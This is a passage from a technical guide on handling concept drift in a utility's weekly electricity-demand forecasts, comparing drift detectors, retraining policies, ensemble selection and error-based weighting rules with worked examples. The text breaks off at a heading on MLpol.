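Recent benchmarks differ on which detector is best. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors with their default settings on 16 classification datasets. ADWIN detected the most changes but also raised more false alarms, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slower. Nearly all the detectors did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift.

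A detector's ranking can also depend on the model whose errors it monitors. On one dataset with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues scored three detectors on speed, missed changes and false alarms. DDM ranked first when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier (with a score of 29.6) and last when it monitored a decision tree (1.1). A utility should therefore test detectors on its own forecasters' errors before choosing one.

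Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which they inserted artificial drift. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best, although Iovine and colleagues had found SEED prone to false alarms. For each dataset, choosing the detectors' settings on the other six gave clearly better results than using the defaults. Before inserting drift, Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift. This also removed seasonality and the correlation between neighbouring observations, two of the main causes of false alarms in forecasting, so the benchmark does not test how well the detectors handle them.

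### What to do after an alarm

An alarm gives the utility four main choices:

- **Retrain the model.** This fixes a lasting change if enough data from the new state exist. Four weeks after the factory closed, a simple average of those weeks was already far better than the old model. A model with twenty inputs would need much longer.
- **Drop forecasters.** Removing those that the change has made useless stops them from pulling the combined forecast in the wrong direction. If the old state returns, the utility may want them back, so it should keep them running outside the ensemble.
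- **Reset the weights.** Going back to equal weights discards a record of accuracy that belongs to the old state. It also discards whatever is still true in that record.
- **Do nothing.** This is right for a false alarm, and usually for a storm that is already over.

A statistically clear change can still be too small to act on. Suppose retraining costs €2,000 in staff time and each GWh of error costs the utility €500 a week. If retraining would cut the average error by 8 GWh, the savings would cover its cost within the first week. If it would cut the error by only 0.1 GWh, that would take 40 weeks, and another change may come first. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) forecasts the performance of the current model and of possible future ones, then weighs the gain from retraining against the cost.

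### Retraining on an alarm or on a schedule

The alternative to using a detector is to retrain on fixed dates. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, compared the two at the bank ING, which forecasts its servers' processor and memory use two weeks ahead. They excluded detectors that track forecast errors because of ING's rules on exporting model output. Instead they used FEDD, which compares features of a stretch of the series, such as its variance and autocorrelation, with those of an earlier stretch. With seasonality in mind, they made the earlier stretch eight weeks long, which is enough to capture weekly patterns but not yearly ones.

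Over 16 series and about nine months of data, retraining on alarms cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67% compared with the monthly schedule. The error was lower on seven series, the same on one and higher on eight, and rose by 0.8% on average. Most of the harm came from one machine, where the error rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory use. That machine's load had short, sudden changes, and after each alarm FEDD was inactive until it had collected a new reference window. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest keeping such series on a schedule and using alarms for the rest.

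They did not test a schedule with equally few retrainings, such as one every two months, so the same savings may have been possible without a detector. The retail study described earlier, Zanotti's (2025) *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, supports this suspicion. Rarer retraining did no harm overall, and moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75%. Forecasts of a range of outcomes worsened more than single-number forecasts as models aged, though usually by less than 6%. Zanotti attributes the good results partly to stable demand in both datasets, so they are a weak guide to results after a sharp change.

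Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, compared retraining after an alarm with retraining on a schedule, using eight forecasting datasets that included electricity, traffic and weather. They also built their own trigger, PILOT, a small network trained to predict from recent errors whether the error is about to rise. The table gives the average rank (1 is best) of five of the seven policies for each of three forecasting networks.

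| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 6.33 | 4.35 | 6.17 |
| Fixed schedule | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.00 |
| ADWIN alarm | 4.13 | 3.21 | 3.71 |
| KSWIN alarm | 3.81 | 5.13 | 3.58 |
| PILOT | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.92 |

The schedule beat both standard detectors, ADWIN and KSWIN, on two of the three networks and was almost level with ADWIN on the third. One reason is that the detectors' alarms were badly timed. Only 52% of ADWIN's retrainings and 51% of KSWIN's came when errors were about to rise, compared with 48% for a schedule that ignored the errors and 71% for PILOT. ADWIN did retrain less often. On one series of transformer temperatures with iTransformer, for example, it retrained about 26 times instead of 35, with nearly the same error (0.402 against 0.401).

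Kwak and colleagues also compared PILOT with a schedule that spread the same number of retrainings evenly over the test period. PILOT had a lower error on seven of the eight datasets. The comparison is hard to interpret because, on one dataset, even spacing gave an error of 0.562, while the ordinary schedule, with about as many retrainings, gave 0.451.

Dasari's classification tests limited the number of retrainings and included the delay before a new model goes into use. With a model that stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining on a schedule was 9.0 percentage points more accurate than retraining on ADWIN's alarms after a sudden change and 16.0 points more accurate after a gradual one. It also beat a rule that retrained whenever the recent error rate passed a limit, by 8.6 and 9.8 points respectively. That rule used at least two thirds of its retrainings on noise before the drift began,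 while ADWIN used only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule when the process kept switching between two states, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The drift always came halfway through the data, so an evenly spaced schedule always had about half its retrainings left after it, which somewhat favours the schedule. A drift after the last scheduled retraining would have favoured the alarms.

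Retraining on a schedule is therefore a sound default when retraining takes few resources. Alarms are worth considering when retraining takes a lot of resources and changes are rare and large, but the utility should compare them with a schedule that retrains equally often.

### An ensemble that changes its members on an alarm

An alarm can also change which forecasters are in the ensemble without retraining any of them. Saadallah, Priebe and Morik (2019), in *A Drift-based Dynamic Ensemble Members Selection using Clustering for Time Series Forecasting*, built such a system, DEMSC, with a pool of 30 trained forecasters from ten families.

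DEMSC computes the correlation r between each forecaster's forecasts and the outcomes over a recent window of W periods, and converts it to a distance √((1 − r)/2). A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. DEMSC stores the smallest distance in the pool as a reference. It raises an alarm when the current smallest distance differs from that reference by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2W)), another form of Hoeffding's bound.

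After an alarm, DEMSC keeps the half of the pool (15 forecasters) most correlated with the outcomes and groups them into clusters with similar forecasts. It then picks the forecaster closest to the centre of each cluster, which limits near-copies in the ensemble. The combined forecast is an average of these members that gives more weight to those with smaller recent errors. The members stay the same until the next alarm, but their weights continue to change.

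The alarm rule uses Hoeffding's bound, which requires independent observations, but successive windows share almost all their data. The paper also gives δ as 0.95, which under its own definition means that the bound holds with a probability of only 5%. With W = 100, the threshold would be 0.016 instead of the 0.122 that δ = 0.05 gives, so small fluctuations would set off the alarm. Correlation also ignores a constant bias. Forecasts of 130, 110 and 120 GWh for demands of 100, 80 and 90 GWh correlate perfectly with demand but are always 30 GWh too high. The weights reflect this error, but only after the forecasters have been selected.

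On 16 series of water use, bicycle rentals, solar radiation, river flow and weather, DEMSC had the best average rank, 2.3, among 18 methods and variants. The plain average of all 30 forecasters ranked 10.4. The closest rival, ADE, which trains a separate model to predict each forecaster's error, ranked 3.1. DEMSC and ADE each beat the other on seven series, but all seven of ADE's wins were statistically significant, compared with three of DEMSC's. DEMSC's main advantage over ADE was speed. It took 66 seconds on average, compared with 157 for ADE.

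Grouping similar forecasters clearly helped, since choosing the top half without grouping ranked 9.2. The effect of the alarm on accuracy is less clear. Saadallah and colleagues did not test the full system with members reselected at fixed intervals, so the good rank may come from how DEMSC selects forecasters and have little to do with when it selects them.

### Reweighting without a detector

Many combination methods skip the alarm and update the weights after every outcome. This avoids having to set a threshold, the hardest decision in drift detection. A rise in error from 10 to 13 GWh took 41 weeks to trigger the CUSUM alarm, but weights based on recent errors can start to move after the first week. A false signal also does less harm, because it shifts the weights slightly instead of replacing a model. In the tests of DEMSC, its average rank of 2.3 was not significantly different from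 the 6.3 of a method that updates exponential weights at every step without a detector.

Dasari's results support the same conclusion for updating the model itself. When a simple linear classifier learned a little from every new outcome, none of the retraining policies beat never retraining by a practically significant margin. However, outcomes arrived immediately in those tests, and large networks may behave differently.

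Continuous reweighting shifts the weights in response to noise even when nothing has changed, and after a sudden change it may leave too much weight for weeks on a forecaster with a long good record. It also requires forecasts from every member at every step. A drift alarm can deal with a sudden change by clearing the old record at once.

The two approaches work well together if the weights adjust continuously and the alarm triggers resource-intensive steps, such as retraining or adding a new forecaster. The detector should then monitor the combined forecast. If the factory closure leaves every member about 30 GWh too high, no set of weights can correct the error, but the CUSUM total passes 40 in the third week.

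## Choosing which forecasters to combine

No set of weights can correct an error that every member makes, so the choice of members limits what any weighting rule can achieve later.

### Why members should err differently

In their 1969 paper, *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either set. Suppose two forecasters are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first has weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

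w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The table gives the results for two forecasters whose errors have standard deviations of 10 and 12 GWh.

| Correlation | Best weight on the first | Combined error, best weight | Combined error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.57 | 6.44 | 6.56 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 7.68 | 7.81 |
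| 0.5 | 0.68 | 9.33 | 9.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 9.98 | 10.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 9.88 | 10.72 |

With uncorrelated errors, the combination has an error of 7.7 GWh, 23% less than the better forecaster alone. With a correlation of 0.8, adding the second forecaster barely reduces the error. At 0.9, the formula gives it a negative weight to cancel part of the error the two share. If weights cannot be negative, it is then best to use the first forecaster alone. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) gives the general condition: both best weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 10/12, or 0.83. These weights assume that the utility knows the standard deviations and the correlation, and estimating them adds error.

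A weak forecaster with different errors can improve a combination more than a good one with similar errors. If the second forecaster's errors had a standard deviation of 20 GWh but were uncorrelated with the first's, its best weight would be 0.2 and the combined error would be 8.9 GWh, compared with 9.98 GWh for the more accurate forecaster with a correlation of 0.8.

We should expect forecasters' errors to be highly correlated, because they all include the same noise in demand. Suppose this noise has a variance of 96, and two forecasters add independent errors with variances of 4 and 48. Their total error variances are then 100 and 144, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Combining the forecasts can reduce the variance the forecasters add, but not the 96 that comes from the noise.

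These calculations assume a stable process, so choosing members on that basis alone can remove a forecaster that would become valuable after a change. For example, the utility could combine its average of 25 past weeks, which it has not updated, with a rule that repeats last week's demand. While demand is stable, their RMSEs are 10.2 and 14.1 GWh, their errors have a correlation of 0.69, and the best weight on the last-week rule is only 0.04. Adding the rule at that weight reduces the error by less than 0.1%.

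From the second week after the factory closure, the average is 30 GWh too high. The same formula works for biased forecasters if mean squared errors replace the variances and the mean product of the errors replaces the covariance. The best weight on the last-week rule is now 0.90, which gives a combined RMSE of 13.8 GWh, compared with 31.7 GWh for the average alone. To have the last-week rule available that week, the utility would have to keep it for years while it was nearly useless.

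### What a theorem about ensembles leaves out

A theorem in *DeepBooTS* appears to promise that any ensemble helps against drift. It states that a weighted ensemble has a lower expected squared error than a single model after the data distribution shifts, because combining reduces variance without raising bias. For L members whose errors have variance V and average correlation r, the reduction is

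V(1 − r)(L − 1)/L

Averaging ten members with an estimation variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the expected squared error by 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the correlation were 1, there would be no reduction.

The proof covers only part of what the theorem claims, because it assumes that the members have equal weights, that the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and that every member remains nearly unbiased. The last two assumptions can hold under input shift, such as a winter with more cold weeks, but not under concept drift. After the factory closure, the 25-week average has a mean squared error of 1,004, of which only 4 is estimation variance. Averaging any number of similar models can remove at most that variance, which would lower the RMSE from 31.7 to 31.6 GWh.

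The bias of a weighted combination is the weighted average of its members' biases. If one member forecasts 30 GWh too high and another 10 GWh too low, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 remove the bias. Reweighting can therefore reduce the bias after a change only if the members' biases differ.

*DeepBooTS* also gives an identity, often called the ambiguity decomposition, that needs no assumption about drift:

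(y − ŷ)² = Σ wᵢ(y − ŷᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(ŷᵢ − ŷ)²

The first sum is the members' weighted average squared error, and the second measures how much they disagree. For the utility's forecasts of 100, 110 and 120 GWh, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the combined forecast is 113 and the disagreement is 61. If demand is 116, the average squared error is 70, so the combined forecast's squared error is 70 − 61 = 9, a miss of 3 GWh. If demand is 130, the average squared error is 350, and the combined forecast's is 350 − 61 = 289, a miss of 17 GWh. Disagreement offsets most of the members' error in the first case, where demand lies among their forecasts, but little of it in the second, where demand is above them all. Moving one member's forecast further from the others also changes its own error, so more disagreement doesn't necessarily make the combined forecast more accurate.

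The paper's network had 15.8% lower error on average than recent competing models. Its "members" are layers of one network, trained together on the same history, so this result is weak evidence about combining separate forecasters after concept drift.

### Different inputs and different histories

Mixing types of model, as Saadallah and colleagues did with their pool of 30 forecasters from ten families, mostly varies the estimation errors. A regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network fitted to the same three years of data, with the same inputs, have all learned the old level of demand, so all three are about 30 GWh too high after the factory closure. Members that use different inputs or different stretches of history can also have different biases.

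In *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023) trained two models with LightGBM, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence. One model used the last 200 observations of each series, and the other used all of them. The model trained on the full history should forecast better in stable periods, while the one trained on recent data should adapt sooner after a change.

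They tried two ways to weight the pair. Error Contribution Weighting (ECW) uses only the latest squared errors, and each model's weight is the other model's share of their sum. If the recent model's latest error is 2 and the full-history model's is 6, the squared errors are 4 and 36 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. ECW adjusts within one step, but it also responds to noise. If two models are equally accurate and their errors are independent and normally distributed, one or the other gets more than 90% of the weight about 41% of the time.

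Gradient Descent Weighting (GDW) starts with a weight of 0.5 on each model. After every outcome, it moves each weight a small step in the direction that would have reduced the combined forecast's error. For a model with forecast ŷᵢ, the correct step is 2ηŷᵢ(y − ŷ), where y is the outcome, ŷ is the combined forecast and η is 0.01. The formula printed in the paper has the squared error in place of y − ŷ, which could only raise the weights when forecasts are positive. The step also depends on the units, so the data need rescaling to values near one. Without rescaling, a forecast of 100 GWh and a miss of 10 GWh would change a weight by 20. The weights don't have to sum to one, so GDW can shrink both forecasts when both are too high, which an ordinary weighted average cannot do.

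Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 2,000 simulated series for each of three types of drift. The table gives the mean RMSE.

| Method | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, all data | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| LightGBM, last 200 observations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Best simple statistical model | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| ECW | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| GDW | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

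GDW was clearly the best, while ECW was about level with the best statistical model. The tests did not include a plain average of the two models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights. The artificial data are also a weak substitute for real drift. Liu and colleagues built each series by joining or mixing two series from the same autoregressive process, with different starting values and random numbers. If this description is taken literally, the relation between past and future values is the same before and after a sudden "drift".

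*Recency-Weighted Temporally-Segmented Ensemble for Time-Series Modeling* (Johnsen, Bøhn and colleagues, 2024) presents ReWTS, a method that divides the past into equal stretches and trains a separate model of the same type on each. For every forecast, it finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that would have minimised the squared error of the combined forecast over a recent look-back window. Because it scores the combination as a whole, it accounts for errors that cancel between models, as the Bates–Granger formula does.

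In a simulation, Johnsen and colleagues trained eight small networks on eight different sine waves, combined them with ReWTS, and compared the result with a single network trained on all eight waves, with as many parameters as the eight together. On the training waves, the average squared error, scaled by the size of the wave, was 0.007 for ReWTS and 0.89 for the single network. The single network did better only on the largest wave, which had dominated its training, and just after each jump from one wave to the next, when the look-back window for ReWTS still held data from the old wave.

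They also forecast the cloudiness of drinking water in Bergen and the nitrate in wastewater from the Oslo region, up to four hours ahead. Across four types of model, ReWTS had a squared error 10% to 70% lower than a single model retrained on all the data. The Bergen data included about two months of false readings during maintenance. Such readings would affect a single model trained on all the data, but in ReWTS they damage only the members trained on those weeks, and the weighting can then exclude those members. The journal version, *Recency-Weighted Temporally-Segmented Ensemble for Time Series Modeling*, tests the method on four public datasets, and the results suggest that it helps most when drift is frequent and the data vary a lot from one period to the next.

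Short stretches are a problem for weekly forecasts. With the utility's noise variance of 100, a 13-week average has an estimation variance of 7.7, compared with about 1 for a two-year average. The plants had a reading every ten minutes, so even a five-day stretch contained 720 readings.

### Keeping and recalling past models

A model trained on an earlier winter can be useful again when winter returns, especially if the return date is uncertain or a continually updated forecaster has lost what it learned last winter.

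Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, keep a pool of networks, each with a short statistical label. The label holds a running mean and a running measure of spread for the data that the network has handled, with 80% of the value from a short-term average and 20% from a long-term one. The pool works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the latest input window.
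2. Find the stored network with the nearest label.
3. If the new mean is more than three of that label's standard deviations away from its mean, copy the network and forecast with the copy. Otherwise, forecast with the stored network.
4. When the outcome arrives, update only the network that made the forecast. Skip the update if the outcome itself looks like a different state.
5. Delete any network whose idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made.

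Suppose the utility's cold-weather network has a label with a mean of 120 GWh and a standard deviation of 5 GWh. An input window averaging 100 GWh is 20 GWh away, which exceeds the limit of 15 GWh, so the pool copies the network for the new state. The original keeps its parameters until the cold returns.

The deletion rule would remove a network used for the eight coldest weeks of its first winter after 12 idle weeks, long before the next winter. To survive the 44 idle weeks in between, the network would need a threshold of at least 5.5. Zhan and colleagues advise raising the threshold for annual seasons, and suggest saving networks to disk instead of deleting them. In their tests, turning deletion off changed the average error by only 0.4%, so a utility with few models can keep them all.

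On eight series, the pool lowered the error in 47 of 56 combinations of series and network, by 3.5% on average. With an older convolutional network, the error fell by 18% on one series of transformer load and 24% on exchange rates. With SegRNN, a newer recurrent network, it fell by less than 2% on every series. On road traffic, the pool never created a second network and the error didn't change. Exchange rates have no obvious seasons, so the large gain there may come mainly from fresh copies adapting to new levels rather than from recall.

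Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*, store data instead of models and refit their specialised members for every forecast. DynaME, their method, finds the strongest cycles in the recent data, such as a day or a week. For each cycle, it fits a small regression to a few past cases at that spacing, such as the same hour one, two and three weeks ago. A general member learns continuously and covers new patterns. A separate small network sets the members' weights from the current input.

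DynaME also has a "danger signal" for drift that no past cycle resembles. It compares the latest known squared error with its running average and shifts weight to the general member when the two differ sharply. On one electricity dataset, the signal reduced the error from 4.91 to 4.07. Because the formula squares the difference, a sudden drop in error also triggers the signal. The error is known only after the whole horizon has passed, so the signal responds slowly for long forecasts.

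Hong and colleagues compared DynaME with four other updating methods on five datasets, three networks and three horizons, and DynaME had the lowest error in 44 of 45 cases. On one series of transformer data, the error was 1.68 with learned weights, 3.00 with a plain average of the members, and 2.06 with a single continuously updated network. Members fitted to a handful of cases can be badly wrong, and equal weights do nothing to limit their effect. Choosing the cycles afresh each time helped less than learning the weights. Fixed daily and weekly cycles gave an error of 1.86 on the same series, and on traffic data they were almost as good as the chosen ones (0.378 against 0.376).

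### When a season returns altered

Recall saves the time needed to relearn a state, so its value depends on how long relearning takes. In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for classification (assigning cases to categories), not forecasting. They used TabPFN, a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed and which classifies each new case by reference to a set of labelled examples, so a stored member is just a set of up to 1,000 old examples.

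When the model could learn a returning state from about 200 examples, recall was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than starting again after each detected drift. For the hardest states, which took more than 1,000 examples to learn, the gain reached 8.5 points. Recall was more accurate than a window of the latest 1,000 examples on 24 of 29 real data streams, and its average gain over all 29 was 0.58 points. A window of 3,000 examples did better than a fixed-segment version of the method on 21 of the 29 streams, but much worse on a few with sharp drift.

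Reusing stored segments can be worse than starting again if the segments mix two states. When Wu and colleagues moved the changes in eight artificial streams to create such mixed segments, the advantage over starting again fell from +3.09 points to −3.67. For the utility, this is a reason not to store a "winter" model trained partly on autumn data.

A returning season may also differ from the stored one. Suppose the utility has stored the average of 25 winter weeks, with an estimation variance of 4. In the new winter it could instead average the n weeks seen so far, with a variance of 100/n. The table compares the two averages, leaving out the noise that affects both.

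| Change in winter demand since last time | Squared error of the stored model | New weeks needed for a fresh average to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 GWh | 4 | 26 |
| 2 GWh | 8 | 13 |
| 5 GWh | 29 | 4 |
| 10 GWh | 104 | 1 |

The stored model is better for the whole season if winter returns unchanged, but if demand is 10 GWh higher, a single week of new data is already a better guide.

The utility can combine the stored model with the fresh average. After four weeks of a winter that is 5 GWh higher, the squared error excluding noise is 29 for the stored model and 25 for the fresh average. Weighting them 0.46 and 0.54 reduces it to 13.4. With noise included, the RMSE is 11.36 GWh for the stored model, 11.18 for the fresh average and 10.65 for the combination, so the improvement is small.

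When a season returns in an altered form, the Continuous Evolution Pool recalls a stored network and keeps training it, or trains a copy if the level has moved too far. It labels each network with only a mean and a spread, so it can recall the wrong one. If the factory closure lowers cold-week demand from 120 to 90 GWh, the nearest label may belong to the network for a mild autumn. DynaME refits its members to recent cycles, so they adapt as new cases replace old ones. ReWTS can only mix the models it has until it trains one on the new stretch. In its simulation, its scaled error on waves with new sizes and speeds was 0.69, more than 90 times its error on familiar waves but well below the single network's 3.13.

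Zhan and colleagues also compared choosing one network at a time with two methods that weight several at once. Choosing one had the lowest error on five of the eight series, and weighting was better on the other three. But the weighting methods also trained every network on every new case, which can erase what a network learned about seasons other than the current one. The test therefore doesn't show whether weighting is worse when the stored networks stay frozen.

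### Pretrained models as members

Pretrained time-series models learn from very large collections of other series and can forecast a new one without any training on it. The errors that come from their training should differ from those of a model fitted only to the utility's own records. Like other forecasters that take recent outcomes as inputs, they can also partly follow a new level.

Zhan and colleagues compared three pretrained models, Amazon's Chronos 2, Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 and Google's TimesFM 2.5, with their own pool of small networks. They didn't combine the two kinds, but the errors show how different a pretrained model would have to be to be worth adding to the pool. The weaker forecaster gets a positive weight if the correlation between the errors is below the number in the last column. This is the condition that Claeskens and colleagues give, assuming unbiased forecasts.

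| Series | Squared error, best small network | Squared error, best pretrained model | Correlation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.256 | 0.355 | 0.85 |
| Transformer load, 15-minute data | 0.228 | 0.350 | 0.81 |
| Road traffic | 0.479 | 0.597 | 0.90 |
| Exchange rates | 0.293 | 0.298 | 0.99 |
| Transformer load, hourly data | 2.458 | 2.237 | 0.95 |

On the exchange rates and the hourly load series, the pretrained model and the small networks are so close in accuracy that almost any difference in their errors would justify including both. On the 15-minute load series, the pretrained model's errors would have to be clearly different to justify including it, and shared noise alone could push the correlation above 0.81. The comparison also favours the small networks, because the table shows only the best of seven for each series, chosen after the results were known. A utility that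 had to choose one in advance would probably do worse, which makes a pretrained member more attractive.

Pretrained models are most likely to add useful variety when the utility has little history of its own, or when a change has just made that history misleading. They take up 43 to 882 megabytes, against 0.33 for the smallest network in the pool, but size matters little for one forecast a week. The utility should check how strongly a candidate's errors correlate with those of the current members, both in quiet weeks and in weeks after a change, because the last-week rule looked worthless until the factory closed.

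## Computing weights from recent errors

The last-week rule will have a low weight after years of being nearly useless, so it can only help once the factory closes if its weight rises quickly. How fast it rises depends on the formula that turns past errors into weights.

The same example illustrates all the rules below. Before a break, forecaster A misses by 2 GWh every week and forecaster B by 4. After it, A misses by 9 and B by 3. Both always err in the same direction, so the combined forecast's error is the weighted average of theirs. Ideally, A would have all the weight before the break and B all of it afterwards. Real errors vary from week to week, but constant ones make it easier to see what each rule does.

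### Inverse squared error over a sliding window

The simplest rule computes each forecaster's mean squared error over the last W weeks and sets the weights in inverse proportion:

w_i = (1/MSE_i) / (1/MSE_1 + … + 1/MSE_N)

In quiet times the squared errors are 4 and 16, so A gets a weight of 0.8 and B gets 0.2. This is the Bates–Granger formula with the correlation set to zero. When errors are positively correlated, the rule gives the weaker forecaster too much weight. With standard deviations of 10 and 12 GWh and a correlation of 0.8, it gives the better forecaster 0.59 instead of the ideal 0.92, which raises the standard deviation of the combined error from 9.98 to 10.27 GWh. The loss is small, and the utility avoids having to estimate the correlation.

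In each week after the break, A's squared error exceeds B's by 81 − 9 = 72. In each quiet week before it, B's exceeds A's by 12. B therefore overtakes A once the weeks after the break fill more than a seventh of the window, which takes 2 weeks with a 10-week window and 8 weeks with a 50-week one.

The window length is the only setting, and the weights are the same whether errors are measured in gigawatt-hours or megawatt-hours. But poor forecasters keep a substantial share of the weight. If the ensemble held ten forecasters like B alongside A, A's weight would be only 0.29. A storm week also counts in full until it leaves the window, and the weights then jump even though nothing unusual happened that week.

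Fading old errors out gradually avoids the jump. The US National Weather Service does this in its National Blend of Models, as Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, describe. It first subtracts each forecaster's recent bias and then keeps a running loss

L_{t,i} = (1 − a) L_{t−1,i} + a ℓ_{t−1,i}

where ℓ_{t,i} is forecaster i's loss in period t, and the weights are inverse to L. From September to May a is 0.025, a memory of about 40 forecasts. In summer it is 0.05, a memory of about 20. Weighting by recent performance is an old idea, which Chatterjee, Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Drift-Adjusted And Arbitrated Ensemble Framework For Time Series Forecasting*, credit to Newbold and Granger.

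### Exponential weights

Exponential weights start equal. After each outcome the rule multiplies every weight by a factor that shrinks with the loss, then rescales so that the weights sum to one:

w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} e^{−ηℓ_{t,i}} / Σ_j w_{t,j} e^{−ηℓ_{t,j}}

Each forecaster's weight is proportional to e^{−ηL_i}, where L_i is its total loss so far and the learning rate η sets how strongly the weights respond to losses. The weights can also start unequal, and *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) treats these starting weights as a prior distribution over the forecasters.

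With absolute error as the loss and η = 0.2, each quiet week multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by e^{−0.4}, or 0.67. After 10 quiet weeks A has 0.98 of the weight, and after 100 weeks B's weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Each week after the break multiplies the ratio by e^{1.2}, or 3.3. B leads once its total loss is smaller than A's. B's total loss falls behind A's by 2 GWh in each quiet week and catches up by 6 GWh in each week after the break, so B needs 20/6, rounded up to 4 weeks, to take the lead after 10 quiet weeks and 200/6, rounded up to 34, after 100. OneNet, a forecasting network, adds a reinforcement-learning component to exponential weights to speed up this switch.

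The learning rate η determines how far the weights move from equal, but it doesn't affect when B overtakes A. When η is near zero, the weights stay nearly equal. When η is very large, as Pfitzner and colleagues note, the rule puts all the weight on whichever forecaster has the best record so far. The right η also depends on the units of the errors, since 0.2 per GWh is the same as 0.0002 per MWh.

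The advantage over inverse squared error is that weak forecasters soon get almost no weight. Ten copies of B would together hold less than 0.4% of the weight after 20 quiet weeks. The weights depend only on differences in loss, so they would be the same if a new event raised both forecasters' errors by 30 GWh. Inverse squared error would move towards equal weights in that case. With errors of 39 and 33 GWh, B would get 0.58.

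### Adding a forgetting factor

To limit the influence of old losses, the utility can shrink the running total before adding each new loss:

L_{t,i} = γ L_{t−1,i} + ℓ_{t,i}

The weights are again proportional to e^{−ηL_i}. With γ = 0.8, a loss from five weeks ago counts about a third as much as the latest one, and the memory length is 1/(1 − γ), or 5 weeks. Chernov and Zhdanov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, worked out exponential weights for losses discounted this way.

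A's lead can't grow beyond 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 GWh, however long the quiet time lasts. From that maximum, the lead falls to 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 GWh in the first week after the break and to 0.8 × 2 − 6 = −4.4 GWh in the second. B is ahead after 2 weeks, whether the quiet time lasted 10 weeks or 10 years.

Adapting this quickly makes the combined forecast less accurate in quiet times. When A leads by 10 GWh, B gets e^{−2} times A's weight, so A holds 0.88 of the total weight instead of nearly all of it. The combined forecast then misses by 2.24 GWh every quiet week instead of 2 GWh.

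Raising η to 0.5 removes this drawback in the example, but only because the errors there contain no noise. A's quiet-time weight would be 0.993, and B would still overtake it in 2 weeks. Suppose instead that A and B are equally good and that the difference between their absolute errors varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 5 GWh. With γ = 0.8, the faded totals then typically differ by about 8.3 GWh. Purely by chance, a difference of that size would move a weight from 0.5 to 0.16 or 0.84 at η = 0.2, and to 0.015 or 0.985 at η = 0.5. The best γ depends on how often the process changes and on how noisy the errors are.

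### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with the problem by adding a second step to the update. The first step is the ordinary exponential update, which gives provisional weights v_i. In the second, every forecaster gives up a fraction α of its weight, and all of them divide the total equally:

w_{t+1,i} = (1 − α) v_i + α/N

With two forecasters and a 5% share, neither weight can fall below 0.025. During a long quiet period with η = 0.2, B's weight settles at 0.07, because each week it gains about as much from sharing as it loses through B's errors. After the break, B's weight rises as follows.

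| Weeks since the break | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's weight | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

B's weight passes one half in the third week. After only 10 quiet weeks, its weight has not fallen as low, so it passes one half in the second week.

The share α reflects a guess about how often the best forecaster changes. A value of 0.05 suits a change about every 20 weeks. If the utility expected one change in 133 weeks, it would set α to 0.0075. A would then hold 0.99 of the weight in stable periods, but B would need 4 weeks to overtake it, which is a good tradeoff when changes are rare.

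*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses fixed share because the method never permanently drops a forecaster and its weights are easy to interpret. Since inflation figures arrive late, the paper uses a variant by Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev that allows for the delay. With a two-week horizon, B would overtake A one week later under every rule in this section.

Fixed share and forgetting both make it hard to detect small differences between forecasters. Suppose A is better than B by only 0.1 GWh a week. With plain exponential weights, A's weight would reach 0.88 after 100 weeks. With a 5% share it would never exceed about 0.59, and with a forgetting factor of 0.8 it would level off at 0.525.

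### MLpol

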